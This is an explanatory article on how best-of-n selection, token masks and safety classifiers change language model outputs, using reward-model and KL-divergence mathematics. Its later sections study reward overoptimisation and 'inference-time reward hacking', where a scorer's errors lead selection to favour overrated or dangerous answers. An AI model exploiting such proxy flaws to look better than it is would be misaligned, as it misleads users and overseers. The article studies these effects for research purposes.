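# Side effects of selecting and filtering language model outputs at inference time

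## What happens between a language model and the text a reader sees?

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Companies that run such models as chatbots or coding assistants often put other software between the model and the user. That software may generate several answers and keep one, forbid certain symbols during generation, or screen requests and replies for dangerous content. A *selection step* is any rule that keeps, drops or replaces outputs, as they are generated or afterwards, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training). The *reference model* is the language model as it behaves before the selection step is applied.

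Selecting or filtering a model's outputs changes the text people receive without changing the model's weights. If a system generates sixteen answers and always shows the highest-scoring one, readers see a different distribution of text from the one training produced. This can also change things the score doesn't measure, such as how varied the answers are or whose harmless questions get refused.

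### From next tokens to whole answers

The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a fragment of one. For each token in its vocabulary the model computes a number, and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, derive it from the chain rule of probability:

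p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 in turn therefore has a probability of 0.36.

To produce text, the software draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a special end marker. The survey *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that this process samples exactly from the model's distribution over whole answers. The same prompt can give a different answer each time, so the effect of a selection step must be measured across the whole distribution of answers, not from a single before-and-after pair.

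Always taking the most probable answer often goes wrong, though it may sound safer than drawing at random. In *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of text generation methods, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) recount that Stahlberg and Byrne searched in 2019 for the single most probable output of translation models and often got the empty string. The survey illustrates the problem with a coin that has a 51% chance of heads. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but nobody should expect to see it.

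Common settings lie between sampling directly from the model's probabilities and always taking the most likely token. Suppose that after "The sky is" a model gives "blue" 0.60, "clear" 0.20, "grey" 0.15 and "falling" 0.05. *Top-k sampling* with k = 2 keeps the two most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities, so "blue" gets 0.75 and "clear" 0.25. *Top-p sampling* keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least p, so with p = 0.9 it drops only "falling". *Temperature* sharpens or flattens the distribution without removing any tokens. A temperature of 0.5 raises "blue" to about 0.85.

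Top-k and top-p sampling are technically selection steps. Providers of commercial models commonly build them in and let customers adjust the settings, so a reference model often includes some selection before anyone adds a further rule.

### Three families of selection step

One family of methods chooses among finished answers. The idea comes from sentence parsing and speech recognition, where a program produced a list of candidates and a second, more computationally demanding scorer reordered it. The simplest modern form is *best-of-n*, in which the software draws n answers from the reference model, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. The scorer can be another neural network or a set of tests that code passes or fails. Majority voting also belongs to this family but needs no scorer. The software draws many solutions to a maths problem and returns the most common final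 answer.

A second family of methods acts while the model is still writing. A *token mask* sets the probability of some next tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Developers use masks mainly to guarantee a format. If another program expects JSON (a common format for structured data), a parser checks the text as the model writes it and allows only tokens that could continue a valid file. Welleck and colleagues give the simpler example of a US phone number. Many commercial interfaces also offer lists of banned words, which work the same way.

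The third family uses a *safety classifier* to flag requests or replies as harmful. The classifier is either a separate model or a probe, a small detector that reads the main model's activations (its internal numbers). It usually outputs a score and flags text that scores above a *threshold* the developer sets. The *true-positive rate* is the share of harmful items that it flags. A harmless item that it flags is a *false positive*, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier flags ten of every thousand harmless requests.

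What the user sees after a flag is a separate decision. The system can refuse, showing a fixed notice instead of an answer. It can resample, drawing another answer from the same model and checking again. This may take many draws, and Welleck and colleagues warn that the process is not guaranteed to stop. Or it can use a *fallback*, sending the request to a different, less capable model. These outcomes feel very different to the user, even when the classifier and threshold are the same.

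### Scores and what they stand for

Each of these steps, except a pure format rule, uses a measurement in place of something harder to measure. The *proxy score* is the number a selection step uses, and the *target quality* is what that number is meant to measure, such as correctness or human preference. The two can differ, as when a program passes all its tests but is wrong on an untested case.

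For open-ended answers the usual proxy is a *reward model*, a model trained on human or machine comparisons to rate an answer with a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The question is who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and are worth checking. The record shows a preference for the longer answer. Training then fits the ratings so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

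P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the rating. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Only differences matter, and adding ten points to every rating would change nothing.

The comparison in PRISM also shows why the proxy can mislead. The preferred answer is more accurate, longer and more cautious than the other, and a single preference label does not record which of these qualities mattered. A reward model could learn from such data to rate caveats highly. Liu and colleagues make the general point that accuracy on held-out comparisons does not establish that a reward model is reliable, because a system that searches for high ratings will favor answers that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data.

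### Why the model does not adjust to the step

Training adjusts a model's weights using gradients. The software computes a score for how well the model is doing, calculates how a very small change in each weight would affect that score, and then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that improves it. This works only if the score changes smoothly with small changes in the weights.

Selecting the highest-scoring answer does not respond smoothly to changes in the scores. If two candidates score 3.1 and 2.9, raising the lower score by 0.1 leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Raising it by 0.3 switches the output abruptly, and the gradient is undefined at the point of the switch. A threshold has the same problem. A filter that blocks replies scoring above 0.50 passes replies scored 0.10 and 0.49 alike but blocks one scored 0.51. Such operations are called *non-differentiable*,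 and returning the item with the highest score is called *argmax*. No useful signal passes back through an argmax or a threshold to the model's weights. In ordinary deployment nobody tries to send one, and the model generates answers just as it would if each went directly to the reader.

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, object to separating training from selection. Standard training aims for the best single answer. A model that will get several attempts at a maths problem might do better by trying different approaches, but standard training doesn't reward that variety.

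Developers can still train a model to account for a selection step that is not differentiable. Chow and colleagues replaced the argmax with a smooth approximation, in which an answer's probability grows with the share of the model's other answers that it beats. They used methods built on this idea to train Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and its best-of-32 accuracy on a set of competition maths problems rose from 26.8% to 30.8%. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes another approach, in which samplers draw several candidates and return one at random, with better-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. Developers can train these samplers as a unit. Both approaches require training that a selection step normally lets a developer skip.

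The more common way to train a model toward a score is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model generates answers, a reward model rates them, and the training algorithm makes highly rated answers more probable. Left alone, this process can push the model into odd corners where the reward model gives high ratings by mistake. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

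maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer drawn from the model in training, π is that model's distribution over answers, and π₀ is the starting model's distribution. E is the average over prompts and answers. The penalty is also averaged over prompts, and τ sets its weight.

*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) × ln(q(y) / p(y))

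The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution q from the old distribution p is the average, over answers drawn from q, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under q divided by its probability under p. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and with natural logarithms its unit is the *nat*. A rule that discards half of the old probability and rescales the rest produces a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Swapping the two distributions generally gives a different number.

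Liu et al. and Welleck et al. both give an exact solution to the objective. The ideal trained model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's rating, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If one answer is rated τ points above another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 2.7. The ratings dominate when τ is small, while a large τ keeps the model close to its starting probabilities.

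Papers on this kind of training often call π₀ the reference policy. The reference model of a selection step is usually a different model, because in a deployed product it has typically been through this training already. A plain best-of-n rule or a blocking rule then shifts the distribution again. No penalty term limits this shift, so its size depends on n or the blocking threshold.

### One prompt, four answers

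Suppose someone asks how to remove limescale from a kettle, and the reference model can give only four answers: use white vinegar; use white vinegar, with step-by-step instructions; boil plain water; or use an acid drain cleaner, also with step-by-step instructions. The reward model scores detailed answers higher and gives the drain cleaner answer the top score. The system applies best-of-2, and then a safety classifier blocks the drain cleaner answer. The probabilities and scores are invented.

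| Answer | Proxy score | Reference model | After best-of-2 | Then block and refuse | Then block and resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinegar | 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.395 |
| Vinegar, with steps | 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.556 |
| Plain water | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.049 |
| Drain cleaner, with steps | 4 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal notice | – | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |

In the best-of-2 column, plain water has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, because it has the lowest score and is selected only if both draws produce it. The drain cleaner has the highest score, so it is selected whenever at least one draw produces it, with a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Short vinegar is selected when both draws produce either short vinegar or plain water and at least one produces short vinegar, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.32. The average proxy score rises from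 2.30 to 2.79, and the distribution moves 0.17 nats from the reference model.

This is an improvement by the reward model's standard, but it nearly doubles the share of dangerous answers. The classifier would block 10% of replies from the reference model alone, but it blocks 19% after best-of-2, because in this example the reward model gives a higher score to the answer that the classifier flags. A developer who measured the refusal rate before adding best-of-2 would underestimate it.

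If the system reruns best-of-2 after each block instead of refusing, it redistributes the missing 0.19 of probability among the three remaining answers in proportion to their existing probabilities. This is *exact conditioning*, which preserves the answers' relative probabilities, as a token mask does not always do. The total distance from the reference model is now 0.27 nats.

The order of the steps can also matter, even when the model, scorer and classifier stay the same. For example, the classifier might mistakenly flag the vinegar instructions and let the drain cleaner instructions through. The drain cleaner instructions then reach the reader 35% of the time if the system picks the better of two candidates and resamples after a block, but 27% of the time if it screens each candidate and replaces the flagged ones before picking the better of two.

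### Why developers use these steps

Developers select and filter outputs at inference time mostly because the alternative is retraining the model. Xiao and Zhu describe training against a reward model as expensive and sometimes unstable, and recommend best-of-n to avoid both problems. *Sailing by the Stars*, Wu's (2025) survey of reward models, likewise finds methods that leave the weights alone most useful where further training is infeasible or too expensive. Welleck and colleagues cite AlpacaFarm, a test bed for such methods, in which picking the best of 1,024 answers was competitive with a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

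Developers also filter outputs because filters are quick to change. A developer who discovers a new kind of misuse can lower a threshold or add a phrase to a blocklist without starting a training run, and can undo the change just as quickly if people complain.

The owner of a closed-weight model sells access to it without releasing the weights. Customers who can't retrain such a model can still use best-of-n, which needs only the finished text, or add a classifier that screens requests and replies. Token masks are harder to add from outside because they need the next-token probabilities. Providers increasingly withhold these, partly for security, so customers are limited to the ban lists and format options the provider offers.

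Selecting and filtering outputs takes extra computation every time the model is used. Best-of-n generates n answers for each one it delivers, and the AlpacaFarm result required generating 1,024 answers per prompt and discarding all but one.

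## How does picking the best of several answers change what comes out?

Keeping only the best of n answers changes the probability of every answer the reference model can give. The size of each change depends only on n and how the scorer ranks the answers.

Take one answer, and let F be the probability that a fresh draw from the reference model scores below it. Assume for now that no two draws ever tie. Best-of-n returns this answer if one of the n draws produces it and the other n − 1 all score lower. Any of the n draws can be the one that produces it, and the rest all score lower with probability F^(n−1). So

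probability after best-of-n = n × F^(n−1) × probability before

Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers makes an answer that outscores 99% of the model's output about 14 times as likely as before. An answer in the middle of the ranking becomes about one two-thousandth as likely as before. Only answers above the 83rd percentile become more likely, and those below it become less likely.

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so it can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was. If the reference model gives some dangerous instruction once in 10,000 replies, best-of-16 can raise that to at most 16 in 10,000, even if the reward model always ranks the instruction first.

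Real models produce ties because they can draw the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that, with ties, the probability of returning an answer is G^n − F^n, where G is the chance that a fresh draw scores no higher than that answer. The best-of-2 column in the kettle example follows this formula. An answer still becomes at most n times as likely, because each extra draw adds at most the answer's original probability.

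### How far the output moves, and how often it wins

The KL divergence from the reference model is the average logarithm of the multiplier n × F^(n−1) over the answers that best-of-n returns. For those answers ln F averages −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Many papers had treated the formula log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference model. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound when the model can produce the same output more than once. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, so its divergence from the reference model never exceeds 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n.

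The formula's error is tiny when every answer is improbable. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is less than 0.0005 nats for best-of-16 when δ is one in a million. But when Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 9B, a Google model, "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already quite inaccurate at n of about 20. Best-of-n therefore shifts the distribution of answers to open-ended prompts by nearly as much as the formula gives, but barely changes it for questions with one obvious answer.

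The *win rate* is the chance that the selected answer outscores a single fresh draw from the reference model. Best-of-n uses n draws, and the fresh draw makes n + 1. Without ties, each is equally likely to score highest, so the selected answer wins with probability n/(n + 1). Ties lower this figure. In the model with two outputs, the win rate levels off at 75% as n grows, counting a tie as half a win.

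| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate by the proxy score | Share of reference output that becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 37% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 17% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% | 6% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% | 0.7% |

These win rates are all based on the proxy score. If a scorer gave every answer a random number, best-of-16 would still have a 94% win rate by that score, but readers would see no improvement.

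How much of the 94% win rate remains when people judge the answers depends on how often the scorer is wrong and on which answers. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures this error as the rate at which the reward model and the true preference disagree about two answers drawn from the reference model. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so it can multiply that rate by at most n. A reward model that misjudges 1% of such pairs could therefore lower best-of-16's win rate by up to 16 percentage points, and by n = 64 the guarantee is weak. The paper proves that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for the true win rate under fairly mild assumptions, but best-of-n can still overoptimise when n is too large.

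### Comparison with training toward the same score

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims to reweight each answer by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's score and τ is the strength of the penalty. This gives the *exponentially tilted* distribution. Tilting uses the size of the scores, while best-of-n uses only their order. Suppose one answer scores 10 and all the others score between 0 and 1. With τ = 1, tilting multiplies the first answer's odds against any other by at least 8,000. Best-of-n would pick that answer just as often if it scored 1.01.

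In the kettle example, tilting with τ at about 1.68 reaches the same average score as best-of-2, 2.79. It gives the drain cleaner answer a probability of 0.24, compared with 0.19 under best-of-2, because best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n and tilting has no such limit. It also leaves plain water at 0.08 instead of 0.04. Overall, tilting changes the distribution slightly less, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats against 0.17. Its divergence is never higher than that of best-of-n at the same average score, because the tilted distribution is by construction the one that reaches a given average score with the least KL divergence.

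Best-of-n and tilting by the score can produce exactly the same distribution. Let F be the share of answers scoring below a given level. Since F^(n−1) equals e^((n−1) ln F), best-of-n is a tilt by ln F, and tilting by the raw scores gives the same result only if they rise linearly with ln F. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that this requires the scores to have a hard maximum and F to shrink exponentially as the level drops. No model with a finite set of answers satisfies the condition exactly. In their example of d equally likely outputs, with scores chosen to fit, the gap between the two distributions shrinks as 1/d².

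Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result for long answers in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*. Best-of-n and the ideal trained model converge as answers get longer, provided that n grows as e to the power of the KL budget. They assumed that each token is independent of the last and that the score is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed window of earlier ones, with the gap measured per token. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, a budget of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats, which requires e^10, or about 22,000, draws. The AlpacaFarm experiment used only 1,024, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why best-of-n competes with trained models at ordinary values of n.

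*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the distribution with the highest win rate against the original model for a given KL divergence from it. That distribution reweights answers by their percentile rank instead of their raw score. Best-of-n's win rate is within one percentage point of this optimum, and the gap is largest at n = 2 and shrinks as n grows. The result assumes no ties, and the scorer that picks the answers also judges the wins.

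Methods with similar win rates can produce different text. Beirami and colleagues analyzed a model with three possible answers, whose probabilities were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. Best-of-n and the method that maximizes win rate for a given KL divergence had almost the same win rate at each KL divergence, but could divide probability among the answers quite differently. Their average scores can also differ. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a three-answer example in which the best answer has a probability of 0.05 and five times the score of the second-best. In that example, plain best-of-n falls clearly short of the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence until n reaches about 50.

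Best-of-n therefore approximates tilting well when the model has many possible answers, each improbable, and rank matters more than the size of the score, but poorly when there are few answers and a rare one scores far above the rest.

### Choosing less greedily

Developers can't sample directly from the tilted distribution. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that drawing even one token correctly requires summing over every possible continuation of the text, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

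*Soft best-of-n* approximates it. The system draws n candidates as before, but picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(r_i/λ) for a candidate with score r_i. The temperature λ plays the same role as τ in training. If three candidates score 3, 2 and 1, then λ = 1 selects them with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while λ = 0.25 selects the top candidate 98% of the time. As λ approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n. As λ grows very large, the scores stop affecting the choice, which is the same as sampling once from the reference model.

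For a fixed λ, soft best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution as n grows, and the KL gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that when scores run from 0 to 1, the gap is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. For λ = 0.5 and n = 16, the gap is small, at most 0.09 nats. For λ = 0.1, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 nats takes about 55,000 draws. This is a worst-case figure, but the method does need many more candidates as λ falls and the choice gets greedier.

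Khalaf and colleagues propose a method with one setting instead of two. For each prompt, *Best-of-Poisson* draws a random number from a Poisson distribution, generates one more candidate than that number, and returns the best one. At the same average score, its KL divergence from the reference model is within 0.007 nats of the tilted distribution's. The calculation assumes that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Developers can meet this condition by replacing each score with its percentile, but the method then approximates a distribution tilted by percentile instead of by the original score.

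Another option is to keep drawing until an answer passes a score threshold, which Beirami and colleagues call *rewind-and-repeat*. This samples exactly from the model's distribution conditioned on a passing score. If a share w of the model's output passes, the KL divergence from the reference model is ln(1/w), the win rate is 1 − w/2, and the system needs 1/w draws on average. At 1.84 nats, the same divergence as best-of-16, the method wins 92% of the time instead of 94% but needs only about six draws on average. With an average of 16 draws, it wins 97% of the time, but the divergence rises to 2.77 nats. A developer with limited computing power might prefer this method, while one who wants to stay close to the reference model would do better with best-of-n.

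### Answers that never enter the pool

None of these rules can return an answer that the reference model didn't generate, so they can't help with a problem the model never solves. If the model produces a correct solution in 1% of attempts, the chance that at least one of n attempts is correct is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 15% for n = 16 and 47% for n = 64. Reaching 95% takes about 300 attempts.

The output can change in jumps as n, the number of answers drawn, grows. Beirami and colleagues simulated a model with five possible answers, the best of which had a probability of one in 10,000. The KL divergence from the original model levelled off early, then rose again at around 10,000 draws, when the best answer started to turn up.

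Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that a better selection rule can't remove this dependence on the reference model. They compare selection with an ideal model that gives only good answers, and define a coverage coefficient C as the ideal model's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's, averaged over the ideal model's answers. If good answers make up 1% of the reference model's output and the ideal model gives them in the same relative proportions, C is 100. For any selection rule, there are cases where the average true quality of its answers falls short of the ideal model's by at least a quarter of √C times the scorer's root-mean-square error. When C is 100, that is 2.5 times the error. This is a worst-case result, and the shortfall will be smaller on some tasks, but it implies that the same scorer can lower quality more when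 good answers are rare.

A good answer in the pool helps only if the scorer picks it. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of research on how to allocate computation, recommends measuring *coverage*, the chance that the pool contains a correct answer, separately from *conditional selection accuracy*, the chance that the system returns a correct answer when the pool has one. Papers on code generation call coverage pass@k. Multiplying coverage by selection accuracy gives the accuracy a user experiences. If coverage is 80% and selection accuracy is 60%, the user gets a correct answer 48% of the time. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the term *generation-verification gap* for the difference between coverage and the accuracy the user experiences, which is 32 percentage points in this case and would be zero only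 with a perfect scorer.

A benchmark score can count a question as solved if any of the candidate answers matches the answer key. A deployed system usually has no key for picking out the correct candidate, so its users get correct answers less often than the benchmark score suggests.

Scorers vary a lot in how reliably they pick out the best answer. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) tested how well a reward model's ranking could decide which answers should get a resource-intensive check. On coding problems, the top-ranked answer was several times more likely to be correct than one picked at random. The signal was much weaker on maths problems, where the chance that a correct answer outscored an incorrect one averaged 0.597 (0.5 is a coin flip). Picking by score still beat picking at random overall, but for a quarter of the maths problems the figure was 0.443 or lower, so wrong answers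 tended to outscore right ones. On problems like these, drawing more answers can make the system less likely to return a right one, even though the pool is more likely to contain one.

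## When does harder selection make answers worse?

An answer can win best-of-n selection because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. As n grows, the winner's proxy score tends to exaggerate its quality more. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder is often someone who has overestimated what the item is worth. Raising n raises the winner's average proxy score, but whether its quality also rises depends on the kind of errors the scorer makes. *Overoptimisation* begins when quality starts to fall while the proxy score keeps rising.

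### Small errors everywhere, or huge errors now and then

Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a noisy scorer measures each answer's quality with a random error of the same typical size. Half the variation in scores then comes from quality and half from error, so an answer's quality is, on average, half its score.

Suppose a faulty scorer gives 99% of answers exactly the right score but adds a bonus unrelated to quality to the other 1%. Each bonus is at least 1,000 points; a quarter exceed 2,000, a ninth exceed 3,000, and so on. If the pool contains no answers with a bonus, the scorer picks the best one. Otherwise it picks the answer with the largest bonus, which is of average quality.

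| n | Noisy scorer: winner's score | Noisy scorer: winner's quality | Faulty scorer: winner's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.22 |
| 1,024 | 4.59 | 2.30 | 0.00 |

As n grows, the noisy scorer overrates the answers it selects by more, from 1.25 points at n = 16 to 2.30 at n = 1,024, but the answers still improve. The faulty scorer selects good answers at first, but their quality peaks at n of about 20 and eventually falls until they are no better than a single random draw. Yet the faulty scorer ranks 99% of random pairs correctly, compared with 75% for the noisy one. A developer who tested both on pairs of answers would therefore choose the faulty scorer, even though it selects worse answers than the noisy one once n passes about 35.

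Normal errors are *light-tailed*, meaning that large errors become rare at least exponentially fast as their size grows. The bonuses are *heavy-tailed* because their frequency falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a similar contrast in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If the reward model's error is light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the ideal trained model reach any level of true quality. With heavy-tailed error, some models get arbitrarily high ratings but are no better than the model they started from.

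The KL penalty fails in the second case because a model can raise its average rating a lot while barely changing its output probabilities. Raising an answer's probability from one in a trillion to 0.1% adds only about 0.02 nats to the KL divergence. If the reward model mistakenly gives that answer a million points, the average rating rises by 1,000. Best-of-n would almost never select an answer this rare, because with 16 draws it would turn up at most 16 times in a trillion. Best-of-n is vulnerable to errors that are common enough to appear among the n answers and that give an answer the highest score in the pool, however large or small that score is.

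Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme ratings in real reward models and found results consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future reward sources could still be heavy-tailed, since such distributions are common elsewhere. Light tails alone don't make a scorer safe, because a real reward model's errors, unlike the noisy scorer's, often depend on the content of the answers.

### The first fitted curve

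Asking people to judge answers at every value of n would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They used the proxies to pick the best of n answers from a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, and scored the chosen answers with the gold model.

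The gold score rose and then fell as n grew. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, the curve that fitted best was

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

The coefficient α gives the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly overoptimisation cancels it. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and so four times the KL divergence. A curve that peaks at n = 19, or 2 nats, would return to its starting level at 8 nats, which takes about 8,100 answers. Selecting from more answers than that would be worse than showing a single draw.

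Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so the match at large n was a real prediction. Larger proxies had a lower β and could withstand harder selection. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Replacing the language model with a 6-billion-parameter one reduced the gain from selection, because the new model's answers were better to begin with, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

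The paper attributes the fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that length is good without limit. Best-of-n then favors increasingly long answers, even past the point where length helps. Errors are concentrated among the top-ranked answers because selection favors the same feature that the reward model misjudges. Independent normal noise can't explain the fall, because the gold score would then keep rising along with the proxy score.

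The experiment measures how far a proxy differs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model differs from people's judgments. People may also prefer an answer that only appears to do what they wanted, and the experiment would not detect this.

### How much more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models to look for one. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested each on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt.

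The gain at the best n grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for linear growth in M. Growth as ln M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and the tests could distinguish the two only for the larger proxies. Under either formula, the gain grows very slowly with more data. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by only about 40%.

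Aouad and colleagues derived the formula from a simplified model in which true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The smaller term sets the limit. A small K leaves some of the data unused, and raising K far past ln(2pM) brings no further gain.

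This formula gives an upper limit on the gain and doesn't predict a fall. The paper proves that the limit is nearly reachable by using scores that equal each answer's expected quality given all the comparison data. With such scores, the winner's average quality equals its average score at any n, so there is no winner's curse. Ordinary ratings don't have this property. Halving every score would give it to the noisy scorer, but the ranking wouldn't change, so readers would get the same answers. Correcting the scores changes what readers see only if the scores are more reliable for some answers than for others.

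### Finding the turning point

Khalaf and colleagues formally define *inference-time reward hacking* for a setting, such as n, that raises both the average proxy score and the KL divergence when increased. Reward hacking occurs if there is a threshold beyond which the average true quality is lower than at the threshold, even though the proxy score and KL divergence keep rising. This *hacking threshold* is therefore the best value for the setting.

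For best-of-n, let u be an answer's percentile by proxy score, from 0 to 1, and let r(u) be the average true quality of answers at that percentile. Without ties, the average quality after selection is the integral of r(u) × n × u^(n−1) over u. Its slope with respect to n is zero when

∫ r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

The paper's method, *HedgeTune*, solves this equation numerically. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and finds the n at which the slope reaches zero.

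For example, suppose an answer's quality equals its score percentile u (as a fraction) up to 0.95, and is zero above that. If we draw n answers and select the one with the highest score, its average quality is n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1). This is 0.45 for a single draw, peaks at 0.62 when n = 4, and falls to 0.39 at n = 16. Selecting from 16 answers is therefore worse on average than taking a single draw, even though the scorer ranks the bottom 95% of answers correctly.

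The paper also states that average quality changes direction at most once as n grows, for any bounded measure of quality, but this is too broad. Suppose answers are acceptable if their proxy scores fall between the 50th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. The share of selected answers that are acceptable is 49% at n = 1, 91% at n = 10, 31% at n = 300 and 99% at n = 5,000, so it changes direction twice. The claim does hold for best-of-n if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Otherwise, HedgeTune could choose a turning point that isn't the best one.

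Khalaf and colleagues tested their approach on 60,000 answers to a single prompt, after deliberately reversing the highest scores. They tuned soft best-of-n, which picks among the candidates at random but favors higher scores. Even when only the top 5% of scores were misleading, it achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n once n reached roughly 50. In a more realistic test with trained reward models, tuning again avoided a fall in true reward. Some reward models' scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, and for those the best setting was to ignore the scores.

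HedgeTune's main drawback is that it needs true scores. A developer can collect them once, from people or from a stronger model that would be too expensive to run on every answer. If the stronger model itself misjudges some kinds of answers, those errors will affect the chosen setting.

### Average quality or win rate?

Theorists disagree about whether best-of-n is a poor method or just needs the right n, largely because they measure success differently.

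Huang and colleagues measure average true quality and assume that the scorer's squared error is small on typical answers from the reference model. This error can grow after selection, which favors unusual answers. Let C now be the coverage coefficient with the selected answers in place of the ideal model's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average overrating after selection is at most √C times the scorer's root-mean-square error before selection.

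For best-of-n without ties, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about half of n. The overrating can therefore reach 2.9 times the root-mean-square error at n = 16 and 22.6 times at n = 1,024. The noisy scorer's overrating at n = 1,024 was only 2.3 times its error. The bound allows for the worst case, where the largest errors are all on the top-scoring answers.

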